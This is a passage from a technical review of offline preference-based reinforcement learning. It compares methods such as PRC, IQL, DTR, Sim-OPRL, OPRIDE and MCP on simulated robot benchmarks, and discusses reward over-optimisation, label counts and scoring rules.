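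Suppose instead that the clone's probability is constant in the box within $r$ of the centre and zero outside it. The second part is then infinite for any action outside the box and the same for every action inside it. Among policies that stay inside the box, only the first part differs, and it favours more random policies, much as SAC's bonus does. Running SAC inside the box therefore amounts to using a KL penalty towards a clone that is uniform over the box.

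Like any support constraint, the box does not stop the policy from choosing an overrated action just inside its edge. Xu and colleagues also accept losing the little information the data contain about rarer actions, because the hard limit makes the learning problem easier.

### Results with single-policy recordings

The December 2023 experiments used four robots: HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2D and Swimmer. For each robot, Xu and colleagues trained a behaviour policy on the true reward. They recorded the behaviour of an "expert" policy that was close to the best achievable and a "medium" one about halfway between expert and random. Each dataset had 100,000 artificial labels on pairs of 20-step clips. All methods used the same reward model and then trained a policy from scratch with SAC for six million steps. The researchers repeated each experiment five times.

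A score is the policy's true return as a percentage of the expert's. The Walker2D expert's return was 3,995, so a return of 2,000 scores about 50. The ensemble column shows results with a penalty based on reward models fitted to five separate parts of the data, and the Gaussian column shows results with a KL-style penalty for departing from a Gaussian behavior-cloned policy. Both penalties had a weight of 0.1.

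| Dataset | Behaviour policy | Clone | No pessimism | Ensemble | Gaussian | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-medium | 48.3 | 47.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 54.3 |
| Hopper-medium | 52.4 | 72.7 | 28.8 | 37.0 | 7.7 | 103.0 |
| Walker-medium | 66.8 | 64.0 | 19.8 | 15.9 | 9.7 | 88.4 |
| Swimmer-medium | 58.8 | 49.7 | 48.7 | 50.2 | 38.1 | 67.0 |
| HalfCheetah-expert | 100.0 | 72.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 100.7 |
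| Hopper-expert | 100.0 | 98.1 | 27.7 | 13.0 | 18.1 | 103.0 |
| Walker-expert | 100.0 | 98.9 | 9.4 | 12.2 | 8.8 | 102.0 |
| Swimmer-expert | 100.0 | 102.0 | 39.2 | 43.4 | 1.0 | 106.0 |
| Average | 78.3 | 75.7 | 21.7 | 21.5 | 10.9 | 90.6 |

Restricting actions to a box outperformed every alternative on every dataset, including the clone and the behaviour policy. The gains over the clone were largest where the clone performed poorly. Comparison with the behaviour policy slightly overstates the benefit of the box, because imitation alone can improve on that policy. On Hopper-medium, the clone already scored 20 points above the noisy policy it copied, and learning from preferences added another 30.

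The other three methods did worse than the clone, which involves no reinforcement learning, in 23 of 24 cases. We can learn little about pessimism itself from results this poor. In the table, the ensemble penalty's average is about the same as that of training with no pessimism, and the Gaussian penalty's is half as high. These averages don't support Xu and colleagues' claim that the two penalties generally learned more efficiently than training with no pessimism.

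A policy trained with a KL penalty shouldn't score 65 points below the clone. As the penalty's weight rises, the optimal policy approaches the clone, so some weight should give about the clone's score if training finds the optimum. A score of 10.9 therefore suggests that the weight was badly chosen, that training missed the optimum, or both. Training from scratch is likely to miss the optimum. With the bell curve above, a policy that starts out 1 away from the clone on all six torques incurs a penalty of about 30 per step, while the reward is at most 1. Hopper and Walker2D episodes end when the robot falls, so a policy that hasn't yet learned to imitate the clone can reduce its total penalty by falling at once.

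The box avoids this problem from the first step because an untrained offset policy outputs small random offsets, so the robot starts out moving roughly as the clone does. The comparison therefore tests the restriction and a good starting point together. A fairer baseline would be an unrestricted policy that started as a copy of the clone.

### Fewer labels

Cutting the number of labels had almost no effect on the restricted policy:

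| Dataset | 3,000 labels | 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-medium | 54.8 | 54.7 | 54.5 | 54.3 |
| Hopper-medium | 102.3 | 103.3 | 99.5 | 103.0 |
| Walker-medium | 90.3 | 89.1 | 88.3 | 88.4 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that a few thousand comparisons are enough to rank policies close to the behaviour policy. *OPRIDE*, by contrast, starts from the observation that offline preference learning needs too many labels, and identifies over-optimisation of the learned reward as one of two main causes. The findings are compatible if tightly restricting actions prevents most over-optimisation, since a rough reward model is then good enough.

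Unusually clean labels may also have helped. According to the December version, they were sampled from the Bradley-Terry formula using the environment's own reward, which produces few labels that contradict that reward unless the reward is rescaled.

On HalfCheetah, however, multiplying the number of labels by 33 left the score at about 54, and the five runs at each label count varied by only a few tenths of a point, so a shortage of labels evidently didn't limit the policy. The box restricting its actions may have, because a policy that can make only small adjustments to medium-quality running may be unable to reach expert running. In the four-part accounting of the loss, the restriction would then account for up to 46 points. Training in the same box on the true reward would settle the question, since the score would stay near 54 if the restriction were responsible and rise if the reward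 model were.

### Mixed recordings and a box in the wrong place

Xu and colleagues also mixed equal numbers of trajectories from the expert and the medium policy. The restricted policy beat both the clone and the medium policy on all four robots:

| Robot | Clone of mixed data | Box, mixed data | Box, expert data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 48.3 | 60.8 | 100.7 |
| Hopper | 81.2 | 100.5 | 103.0 |
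| Walker2D | 92.7 | 104.0 | 102.0 |
| Swimmer | 50.0 | 93.8 | 106.0 |

HalfCheetah stands out because the restricted policy did worse than the behaviour it learned from. The recordings average about 74, halfway between the medium policy's 48.3 and the expert's 100. Half of them showed expert running, and labels generated from the true reward should have heavily favoured those clips, but the policy still scored far below them.

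This could be because the box has a single centre. PRC's general form allows every action to which the clone gives a probability density of at least $p$. A deterministic clone has no densities, so Xu and colleagues assume that actions closer to the clone's output are more likely, reasoning that nothing is known beforehand about the shape of the behaviour policy's distribution. The assumption fails when the recordings contain two separate clusters of actions.

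Suppose that in some state half the recordings apply a torque of 0.8 and half apply −0.8. The clone's loss adds up the distances between its output and the recorded torques. This total is the same for every output from −0.8 to 0.8, so the clone may well output 0. If it does, and $r = 0.2$, the policy can choose only torques between −0.2 and 0.2. This range excludes both recorded torques, so every action the method allows in that state is out of distribution.

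If the clusters are uneven and 60% of the recordings apply 0.8, this loss is lowest at exactly 0.8. The box then covers the majority and excludes the other 40%, so it excludes the expert's actions if the expert is in the minority. With squared distances, which many engineers use for cloning, the best output would be the average, 0.16, and the box would again miss both clusters. A neural network also tends to change its output gradually from one state to the next, so if the majority action switches between neighbouring states, the clone passes through the values in between.

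The clone of mixed HalfCheetah data scored the same as the medium policy alone, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. A clone can also score lower than the single policy it imitates, as one did on HalfCheetah-expert, with 72.4. Counting how often the expert's recorded torques fall inside the box would test the explanation directly. A possible fix, based on BCQ's approach, is to draw several candidate actions from a generative model and put a small box around each.

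Even with a single cluster, the box only approximates a threshold on probability. If six independent torques each have a standard deviation of 0.1 around the clone's output and $r = 0.2$, the box allows an action with all six torques at the edge, where the density is about 0.000006 of its peak. It forbids an action with one torque 0.21 away and the other five at the centre, although the density there is 0.11 of its peak, some 18,000 times higher. A fixed $r$ also ignores differences between states. A walking robot may need precise torques as its foot lands but tolerate a wide range in mid-swing.

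### Results on the D4RL recordings

The October 2024 version replaced these datasets with nine public ones from D4RL and used a million labelled pairs for each. D4RL's score sets a random policy to 0 and an expert to 100:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}.$$

D4RL's reference expert for Walker2D has a return of about 4,592, higher than that of the expert in the earlier experiments. A return of 3,500 scores 76 on D4RL's scale but would have scored 88 on the earlier one, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

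| Method | Total over nine datasets | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Training with the true rewards | 730.5 | 81.2 |
| PRC | 669.6 | 74.4 |
| Relabelling plus IQL | 587.4 | 65.3 |
| KL penalty | 530.2 | 58.9 |
| No penalty | 521.3 | 57.9 |

Xu and colleagues' method scored within 7 points per dataset of training with the true rewards, and about 16 points per dataset above the runs without a penalty. The later baselines were strong enough to make the comparison meaningful. The 16-point lead is large, but much smaller than the 69 points in the earlier experiments. The recordings, labels and baseline scores all changed between the versions, so no single cause accounts for the difference.

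The KL penalty gained only 1 point per dataset over no penalty. Xu and colleagues argue that a soft penalty restrains reward hacking but leaves the search as hard as before. The penalty may instead have had the wrong weight for these tasks. It is hard to separate these explanations without results for a range of weights, including the learned reward that the policy reached at each weight.

The KL penalty beat PRC on Hopper datasets. The reason may be that Hopper has three torques, while Walker2D and HalfCheetah have six. Searching all of Hopper's actions is therefore easier, so restricting them saves less effort but can still exclude good actions. Nobody has tested this explanation.

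Relabelling plus IQL trains only on recordings scored by the reward model. PRC outperformed it by 9 points, but the two methods had unequal resources because PRC's policy could practise in the simulator throughout training.

### Hacking or a failed search

The experiments include both hacked runs and runs in which the search failed, which can be distinguished by how well the policy does on the learned reward. In the December 2023 runs without pessimism, learned and true reward followed inconsistent trends on Walker-expert and Swimmer-medium, which Xu and colleagues attribute to over-exploitation of the reward model. On HalfCheetah-expert the policy never did better than a random one, which they treat as a failure of optimisation. Both problems also appear in the October 2024 version, where the learned reward diverges from the true reward for some baselines and others do poorly even on the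 learned reward.

Inside the box, learned and true reward rose together on all eight of the earlier datasets. This is the best evidence that the restriction reduces hacking, because it shows that the reward model ranked nearby policies in roughly the right order. However, the result covers only one range of policies, with one choice of $r$ and a fixed number of training steps, and errors might also appear inside the box with longer training.

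One reason to think the search is easier is that the action space is smaller. With $r = 0.2$, each torque has a range of 0.4 instead of 2, a fifth of the original. The box therefore contains $0.2^6$, or 1/15,625, of the full volume for six torques, 1/125 for Hopper's three, and 1/25 for Swimmer's two.

If volume makes the search hard, unrestricted training should do worst on robots with many torques, and it did. Without pessimism, the December 2023 scores averaged 7 on the two robots with six torques, compared with 28 on Hopper and 44 on Swimmer, which have fewer torques. But four robots are too few to rule out other explanations, and these four differ in much besides the number of torques.

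The volume of the action space can't be the whole explanation, because Xu and colleagues trained their experts in the full space. They used reinforcement learning on the true reward, and the HalfCheetah expert reached a return of 11,575. Learning failed on the same robot with the same torques only when a learned reward replaced the true one. The October 2024 version also reports that rewards trained on preferences are harder to optimise than true rewards.

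The recordings suggest that this happens because expert clips only allow comparisons between good running and slightly better running. A reward model fitted to them has no examples of a robot flailing on the ground, which is where a policy trained from scratch starts. McKinney and colleagues proposed the same explanation for their relearners, which did worse when the reward model was trained on data from a well-trained agent.

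The reward model's output function may add to the difficulty. In the December version, this function is a hyperbolic tangent, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. If the network's raw output rises from −0.5 to 0.5, the reward rises by 0.92, but if it rises from −3 to −2, the reward rises by only 0.03. If the network gives all clumsy movement very low raw outputs, a policy's reward would barely change as the policy improves from terrible to bad.

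On this account, the box makes the search easier mostly because of where it is, and its size matters less. An equally small box around useless torques wouldn't help. Xu and colleagues make a similar point when they say the search is also easier because the clone usually performs decently, so the policy starts near behaviour with high learned reward. An engineer could get some of that benefit by starting an unrestricted policy as a copy of the clone, but the policy could later move away from the clone's behaviour and hack the reward, which the restriction would help prevent.

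### Choosing which policy to score

Xu and colleagues report the best policy found during training, judged by its true reward. A run that climbs to a true score of 85 and then collapses to 40 would count as 85. A learner without access to the true reward can't choose a policy this way. It can keep the last policy or the one with the highest learned reward, but either may be terrible if the run involved reward hacking.

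Under this rule, luck can also raise the reported score. If a policy's true quality stays at 80 throughout training and an experimenter measures it 100 times, with independent random errors that have a standard deviation of 4, the highest measurement will be about 90 on average. This effect alone could explain leads of 2 or 3 points over the behaviour policy, such as those on Hopper-expert and Walker-expert, but not the 51-point lead on Hopper-medium.

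Between two trained methods, the bias usually favours the less stable one, whose scores vary more. *Offline Preference-Based Value Optimization* (Kang and Oh, 2026) lists unstable training and high variance among the practical weaknesses of existing offline preference methods. In the December 2023 runs on Swimmer-expert, training without pessimism averaged 39.2 with an interval of 47.6 on either side, compared with 2.4 for the box. Scoring the final policy might therefore widen PRC's lead over its baselines, even as it lowered the scores.

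### Choosing the radius

The October 2024 version doesn't give the value of $r$ used for its results, and there is no obvious way to choose a good one without the true reward. The learned reward can't guide the choice because a larger box allows every policy that a smaller one does, so its highest learned reward is at least as high. With perfect optimisation, choosing $r$ by learned reward would therefore always favour the largest box. An experimenter can try several values and keep the one with the best true return, but the learner isn't supposed to have that information.

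An engineer can use the recordings to help choose $r$, taking the smallest value that covers most of the recorded actions. If the torques vary independently around the clone's output with a standard deviation of 0.1, $r = 0.2$ covers 95% of the values of each torque but only 76% of actions, because all six torques must fall within range. Covering 95% of actions requires $r \approx 0.26$. Choosing $r$ this way keeps the policy near the recorded torques, but the reward model may still be inaccurate in parts of the box, and the box may not contain anything much better than the clone.

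### Artificial labels and a real simulator

In all these experiments, a program labeled the clips using the same Bradley-Terry formula that the reward model assumes, and both the true and learned rewards are sums over steps. Human preferences may not fit these assumptions. A person would also struggle to judge the clips, since 20 steps of Walker2D last 0.16 seconds. With longer clips, each label gives less information about each step, so the reward model could be less accurate inside the box than it was here.

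PRC also needs an environment to train in. Six million steps of Walker2D amount to about 13 hours of walking, which a real robot could do, and restricting the robot's actions would probably make those hours safer than unrestricted trial and error.

An engineer who can run the new policy in an environment also has less reason to keep the labels fixed, because they can record the policy and ask people to compare the clips. Ibarz and colleagues' Atari agents recovered from reward hacking this way. PRC is most useful when running the robot is easy but asking people for more comparisons is difficult or impossible.

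## Experiments that use only logged data

In the logs-only setting, a policy can't be trained in a simulator as PRC's was. The usual approach is *relabelling*. The reward model scores every recorded step, and an offline algorithm learns from those scores. These algorithms guard against unrecorded actions but not against wrong rewards, and a good final score often doesn't show which of the two problems a method has solved.

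### How IQL avoids unrecorded actions

Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. They add the reward for the current step to the value of the best action in the next state:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \hat r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

The maximum covers every action, including those that nobody recorded in $s'$. The values of unrecorded actions are extrapolations, and the maximum tends to select overestimates. In a simulator, the policy would try the overrated action and its estimated value would fall. With logs alone, the error remains and spreads to the values of earlier steps.

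Implicit Q-learning (IQL), from Kostrikov, Nair and Levine's *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021), never uses the value of an unrecorded action. It replaces the maximum with a state value $V(s')$, which it fits to the Q-values of recorded actions by minimising an *expectile loss*:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{data}}\Big[\,\big|\tau - \mathbf{1}\{Q(s,a) < V(s)\}\big| \, \big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)^2\Big].$$

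With $\tau = 0.5$ this is ordinary squared error, and $V$ is the average. With $\tau = 0.7$, actions with Q-values above $V$ get a weight of 0.7 and the others get 0.3, so $V$ is above the average. Suppose a quarter of the recorded actions in some state have a Q-value of 1 and the rest have 0. Then $V$ is 0.25 for $\tau = 0.5$, 0.44 for 0.7, 0.75 for 0.9 and 0.97 for 0.99. $V$ can't exceed 1, the best recorded value, even if the network would output 10 for some unrecorded action, because the calculation uses only recorded actions.

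The policy then imitates the recorded actions, weighting each by $e^{\beta(Q - V)}$. *OPRIDE* and Wang and Zhou both list $\tau = 0.7$ and $\beta = 3$ for IQL. With these settings, a good action in the example gets about 20 times the weight of a bad one, which raises the share of good actions from 25% to 87%. The resulting policy is the optimum under a KL penalty with $\alpha = 1/3$, except that Q-values replace rewards.

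Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2020, does evaluate unrecorded actions but pushes their values down. It adds a multiple of this penalty to the training loss:

$$\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{data}}[Q(s,a)].$$

If a state has one recorded action with a value of 1 and one unrecorded action with a value of 3, the penalty raises the recorded action's value and lowers the unrecorded action's value, each with a gradient of magnitude 0.88. Both gradients are close to zero once the unrecorded action's value is well below the recorded action's.

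Neither algorithm checks whether a recorded step's reward is too high. In Tu and colleagues' example of a wrong path made of recorded steps, IQL prefers the wrong path if $\tau$ is above 0.8, but not at the usual 0.7. A higher $\tau$ gives more weight to the best recorded continuation from each state, so IQL stitches more readily and relies more on the reward model being right.

*STAR*, by Bai, Zhao and colleagues, is designed to limit both kinds of error. It keeps the policy close to a second set of value estimates, computed with a soft maximum over recorded actions only. For the reward model, it replaces the labels 1 and 0 with $1-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. When each pair has a single label, the ordinary loss keeps falling as the gap between the two clips' learned rewards grows, so training can make the gap arbitrarily large. With the softened labels, the loss is lowest at a gap of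 $\ln((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$, which is 2.2 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

### When wrong rewards give good policies

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained offline algorithms on deliberately wrong rewards. They set every reward to zero, drew rewards at random, or reversed the sign of the true ones. Many of the resulting policies still performed well. They attribute this to pessimism combined with the way people collect data.

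Suppose every recorded robot walks steadily, and the reversed rewards range from −1 to 0, with walking at −0.6 per step. A pessimistic learner assigns the lowest reward, −1 per step forever, to anything outside the recordings. With a discount factor of 0.99, walking is worth −60 and leaving the recordings is worth −100, so the learner keeps walking. It would do the same with the correct rewards. The reward can affect what the learner does only when the recordings contain both good and bad behaviour.

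When IQL is trained with zero rewards, all Q-values and state values should be zero. Every logged action then gets the same weight, so the algorithm simply imitates the data and learns a competent policy if the logged behavior is competent.

A high score after relabelling may therefore come from pessimism and good recordings, with little help from the reward model. *OPRIDE* tested this on seven tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm problems. A scripted controller with added noise produced 50 of the 1,000 recorded trajectories for each task, and a version that acted at random 80% of the time produced the other 950. The last two columns show the best of four existing methods on each task and then OPRIDE itself, all of which learned a reward from ten comparisons.

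| Task | Zero reward | Random reward | Reversed reward | Best existing method | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee-push | 7.6 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 42.0 | 59.4 |
| Disassemble | 9.3 | 16.8 | 10.1 | 8.4 | 26.6 |
| Hammer | 38.1 | 46.1 | 22.6 | 33.6 | 50.3 |
| Push | 57.5 | 34.4 | 4.6 | 30.7 | 59.1 |
| Push-wall | 81.9 | 80.1 | 17.6 | 89.2 | 102.2 |
| Soccer | 33.3 | 41.1 | 44.0 | 51.3 | 45.4 |
| Sweep | 29.0 | 29.0 | 24.9 | 73.0 | 78.5 |

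On disassemble, hammer and push, a reward of zero beat all four existing methods. Preference Transformer, a widely used baseline with a transformer reward model, averaged 27 over the seven tasks, compared with 37 for a reward of zero. A reward model trained on ten labels can evidently be worse than a reward of zero. On coffee-push and sweep, however, a good reward made a large difference.

The zero-reward column is hard to interpret because its scores, 57.5 on push and 38.1 on hammer, are far higher than those for plain imitation, which *OPRIDE* reports as 1.2 and 13.2 in a separate test. If IQL had produced both sets of scores, they should be about equal. According to the appendix, the wrong-reward runs used Li and colleagues' own code and settings, so the algorithm may have been different.

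Researchers have responded by choosing their datasets more carefully. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) screened the D4RL datasets by comparing policies trained on the true rewards with policies trained on zero or constant ones. If the policies score about the same, the dataset can be of little use for studying reward learning. For *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) instead built new Meta-World datasets from the stored experience of partly trained agents with a success rate of about 50%. According to Wang and Zhou, policies trained on random or constant rewards don't perform well on this data.

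Even on suitable datasets, the score for a learned reward needs to be compared with the scores for an uninformative reward and the true reward. If those were 70 and 80, a learned reward that scored 78 would have recovered most of the possible improvement, but only 8 points. A score of 70 would be a much greater achievement if the other two were 20 and 80, because the learned reward would have added 50 points.

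### Imitating the trajectories with high returns

Tu and colleagues designed their method, DTR, to limit stitching that depends on overrated steps. Its policy is a Decision Transformer, a sequence model that learns to predict the recorded action from recent states and the *return-to-go*, which is the total learned reward from the current step to the end of the trajectory. To use the model, an engineer specifies a high return-to-go, and the model outputs the kind of action that preceded high totals in the data. Those totals come from whole recorded trajectories, so an overrated step can't give a high total to a combination of steps that was never recorded.

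Imitation of this kind is also poor at combining good pieces of different recordings, so DTR adds a value network. The policy minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}} - \lambda\, Q(s, \hat a),$$

where $\hat a$ is the policy's own action. The weight $\lambda$ starts at zero and rises steadily, so the policy first learns to imitate and only later searches for higher values. At each step of a run, DTR proposes one action for each of five return targets, from half to twice the highest recorded return, and takes the one with the highest Q-value. This brings back a maximum over uncertain values, but only over five actions that probably resemble recorded ones.

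DTR also normalises the scores of several reward networks separately, then averages them. Tu and colleagues found that the raw scores of different steps were nearly equal, which gives the policy little to learn from. Normalising the average would enlarge the differences but also the errors. A network whose scores vary ten times as much as the others' would also dominate a raw average, whereas normalising first gives every network the same influence.

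They tested DTR on nine D4RL locomotion datasets with human preference labels.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Decision Transformer alone | 67.5 |
| Relabelling plus IQL | 73.3 |
| Decision Transformer with a value network (QT) | 78.3 |
| DTR without normalised rewards | 80.3 |
| DTR with a constant weight on values | 79.6 |
| DTR | 82.9 |

Nearly half of DTR's total gain over IQL comes from one dataset, Hopper-medium, where the score rose from 50.8 to 90.7. On HalfCheetah-medium, it rose only from 43.3 to 43.6. The IQL scores come from an earlier benchmark, so differences in implementation may account for part of the gap. On tasks where a simulated hand manipulates objects, DTR averaged 49.1, compared with 38.1 for IQL and 41.3 for the Decision Transformer alone.

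Tu and colleagues also repeated the locomotion tests with the true rewards, and normalisation made the policy worse, so its benefit seems specific to learned rewards. They scored the final policy of each run. Scoring the best policy found during training would have raised DTR's average from 82.9 to 85.1, which gives some idea of how much the more generous scoring rule in the PRC experiments can raise results.

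### Choosing what to compare

DTR uses whatever comparisons it receives. Other methods keep the recordings fixed but choose which trajectories people should compare. Training several reward models and asking people to compare the pair on which the models' predictions differ most can use up labels on behaviour that no good policy would show. In *OPRIDE*'s example, two actions end the episode with uncertain rewards, while two others lead to states with high returns. Comparing the first two would reduce uncertainty about the reward without helping to find the best policy.

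Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose asking about simulated trajectories. Their method, Sim-OPRL, works as follows:

1. Learn a model of the transitions from the recordings.
2. For each reward model in an ensemble, train a policy that is optimal for it inside the learned transition model, with a penalty for going where the transitions are uncertain.
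3. Simulate these policies, and ask a person to compare the two trajectories on which the reward models disagree most.
4. Update the reward models and repeat. At the end, train a policy on the average reward minus penalties for uncertain rewards and uncertain transitions.

Sim-OPRL can resolve cases that labels on recorded trajectories never could. In Zhan and colleagues' example, all recordings end in $a, b$ or $b, a$, so comparing them can't show which action is good. The two candidate policies would choose $a, a$ and $b, b$. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a person comparing those two prefers the one with the higher true reward 88% of the time, so a few labels are enough to identify the good action. Pace and colleagues prove a bound for Sim-OPRL that doesn't include the coverage factor for rewards, which can be enormous for recorded trajectories.

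The remaining bound depends on the transition model, and more labels can't correct that model's errors. If the goal is to come within 20 points of the best policy on a scale from 0 to 100, and transition errors may already account for 10 of those points, the learner needs about four times as many labels as it would with perfect transitions. The table shows how many labels each strategy needed to reach that goal.

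| Task | Recorded pairs, chosen by disagreement | Simulated pairs (Sim-OPRL) | Pairs from the real environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small toy problem | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid world | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four-room maze | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah, random recordings | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis treatment simulation | 642 | 225 | 75 |

Learning from simulated pairs always took fewer labels than learning from recorded ones, and it saved the most labels on the sepsis task. Pace and colleagues point out that experts who judge simulated patients needn't see confidential records. But a doctor may struggle to judge a patient history that the learned model got wrong. The last column also shows that access to the real environment would still have cut the number of labels by two-thirds. In the toy problem, near-optimal recordings worked best, but fully optimal ones had too little variety for learning a reward.

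OPRIDE asks only about recorded trajectories, but it chooses them by disagreement about value, not reward. It trains two reward models and a value function $V_i$ for each, then selects the pair that maximises

$$\big|\big(V_1(\tau_1) - V_2(\tau_1)\big) - \big(V_1(\tau_2) - V_2(\tau_2)\big)\big|.$$

If the first function values two trajectories at 5 and 3 and the second values them at 2 and 4, the result is (5 − 3) − (2 − 4) = 4, and a preference label will show which function ranks them correctly. If the second function is instead 3 lower than the first on both trajectories, the result is 0, because no comparison could reveal a constant difference.

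To limit reward hacking, OPRIDE also reduces the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.7 for the 30% of steps with the most uncertain values. If the next state is worth 50, it contributes 35 instead of 49.5. This is pessimistic only when future values are positive. If the next state is worth −50, the same change raises its contribution from −49.5 to −35. The theory in *OPRIDE* assumes rewards between 0 and 1, but an engineer using a learned reward has to set the zero point so that future values are positive.

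An ablation on seven Meta-World tasks, with ten labels per task, tested the two ideas separately. Preference Transformer averaged 46, and random comparisons with the lower discount averaged 58. With the same discount, choosing comparisons by reward disagreement averaged 57, while choosing them by value disagreement averaged 83. Choosing by value disagreement therefore added about twice as much as the pessimism from the lower discount. On the peg-insertion task, it raised the score from 14 to 79.

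### Planning against an unfavourable model

Wang and Zhou's method, MCP, accepts a fixed set of comparisons and applies pessimism to both the reward and the transitions. After fitting a reward model $\hat r$ and a transition model $\hat P$, it solves

$$\max_\pi \min_{r, P} \; J(\pi; r, P) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r] + \lambda_1 D(r, \hat r) + \lambda_2 D(P, \hat P).$$

The inner minimisation searches for a reward and transitions under which the policy does badly compared with the recordings. The terms $D$ measure how far these depart from the fitted models on the recorded data, so an unfavourable change adds only a small penalty where data are scarce. Like the practical version of FREEHAND, MCP alternates between updating the unfavourable models and improving the policy.

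Wang and Zhou prove that MCP can compete with any policy that the data cover. Their implementation is further from the theory. It simulates only about two steps at a time from recorded states, adds a penalty that favours recorded actions, and uses weights adjusted for each dataset. On the Meta-World recordings from Choi and colleagues, with 1,000 labels, the success rates in per cent were:

| Task | IQL, true rewards | Relabelling plus IQL | APPO | MCP |
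|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button press | 88.3 | 8.5 | 59.0 | 62.9 |
| Button press behind a wall | 56.3 | 0.5 | 63.0 | 69.7 |
| Box close | 93.4 | 27.0 | 34.2 | 10.5 |
| Sweep | 98.3 | 87.5 | 17.4 | 20.8 |
| Sweep into | 78.8 | 26.0 | 18.2 | 34.1 |
| Dial turn | 75.4 | 69.4 | 81.4 | 48.4 |
| Drawer open | 100.0 | 98.4 | 98.6 | 99.1 |
| Lever pull | 98.5 | 89.0 | 77.0 | 83.3 |
| Average | 86.1 | 50.8 | 56.1 | 53.6 |

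MCP has the best average rank across tasks, but APPO, an earlier conservative method by Kang and Oh, has a higher average success rate with both 500 labels (54% against 49%) and 1,000 labels. Wang and Zhou's description of MCP as having the best mean performance is therefore true of its rank but not of its success rate.

On these recordings, every method with a learned reward scores at least 30 points below IQL with the true rewards on average. Reward errors reduce performance substantially here, and conservative planning has recovered only a small part of the loss. On the sweep task, it seems to have hurt performance. Plain relabelling succeeded 87.5% of the time, so the reward model must have been adequate, but both conservative methods succeeded only about a fifth of the time. The button tasks show the opposite pattern.

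Pessimism appears to be essential within MCP. On the lever task, removing either $D$ penalty produced a policy that made little progress. When Wang and Zhou randomly flipped some labels on the drawer task, MCP's success rate fell more slowly than plain relabelling's. In two harder simulations, a humanoid and a four-legged robot, MCP earned 65% and 74% of the return from training on true rewards, more than both APPO and plain relabelling.

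### Human labels

Wang and Zhou mention real human feedback in their introduction, but they explain in the appendix that a program assigned the labels from the true reward. It marked two 25-step clips as equal if their total rewards differed by 12.5 or less, and otherwise always preferred the clip with the higher total. People are unlikely to be so consistent, so the results may not hold with human labels.

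The cleanest test would be to have people and a program label the same pairs, then train the same algorithm on each set of labels. Tu and colleagues used only human labels, from the crowdsourced Uni-RLHF collection (Yuan and colleagues, 2024). *OPRIDE* allows an indirect comparison because it reports scores on six of the same D4RL datasets, with artificial labels and a default budget of ten comparisons. Both columns below show results for IQL trained on relabelled recordings, though the reward models differ.

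| Dataset | Ten artificial labels | Uni-RLHF human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper-medium | 36.9 | 50.8 |
| Hopper-medium-expert | 68.0 | 94.3 |
| Walker2D-medium | 71.7 | 78.4 |
| Walker2D-medium-expert | 109.4 | 109.4 |
| HalfCheetah-medium | 42.1 | 43.3 |
| HalfCheetah-medium-expert | 81.9 | 91.0 |

Tu and colleagues' human-labelled set contains 2,000 pairs, but on two of the datasets, ten artificial labels did about as well. This suggests that learning from these datasets takes hardly any reward information, the same problem that Li and colleagues found, so the result is not evidence that human and artificial labels are equally good. The Hopper datasets are more informative because the scores differ by 14 and 26 points, but the numbers of labels differ too. Xu and colleagues' runs of relabelling plus IQL, with a million artificial labels per dataset, averaged 65.3 on D4RL, below the 73.3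 with human labels on Tu and colleagues' nine datasets. These results at least give no sign that human labels make the pipeline fail.

Other human labels show how much the reward model can matter. Bai and colleagues used 500 labelled pairs for the Hopper-medium-replay dataset from Kim and colleagues' *Preference Transformer* (2023). With these labels, a standard reward network scored 11.6 (standard deviation 30.3), while Preference Transformer's reward model scored 84.5. Tu and colleagues report 87.1 for a standard network on the same recordings with Uni-RLHF's labels. The difference between the two standard networks' scores comes from either the labels or the implementation, but the published scores don't show which.

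In four maze tasks with a simulated ant, Bai and colleagues' method averaged 58.7 with human labels, almost the same as IQL's 58.8 with the true rewards. The standard reward network averaged 20.2. So human labels can support good policies on tasks where a poor reward model greatly lowers scores. But Bai and colleagues also changed the policy training, so matching IQL doesn't mean that the learned reward was as good as the true one. On Hopper-medium-expert, their method scored 96.8. With the true rewards, IQL scored well below that, at 73.6, but another offline algorithm reached 101.2.

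*OPRIDE* also includes a test with people, in which 15 experienced players each made 50 comparisons per game for five Atari games. OPRIDE scored highest in all five, with 257 points in Breakout against 154 for the next best method. But the test had no runs with artificial labels on the same games, so the effect of human error is unknown.

Wang and Zhou flipped labels at random, which imitates only one kind of human error. Random mistakes on a pair cancel out as more people label it. But if most annotators prefer a lively gait to a fast one, additional labels make the reward model more confident that liveliness is the goal. Pessimism about behavior that is rare in the data won't help, because the recordings may contain plenty of lively walking.

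## Evidence from language models

For a language model, the state is the text so far, and an action is the next token, or the whole reply in analyses that treat a reply as one decision. An out-of-distribution action is text unlike the reward model's training data. It may contain an unusual token or consist of ordinary words in an arrangement that no annotator compared, such as a reply that apologizes forty times.

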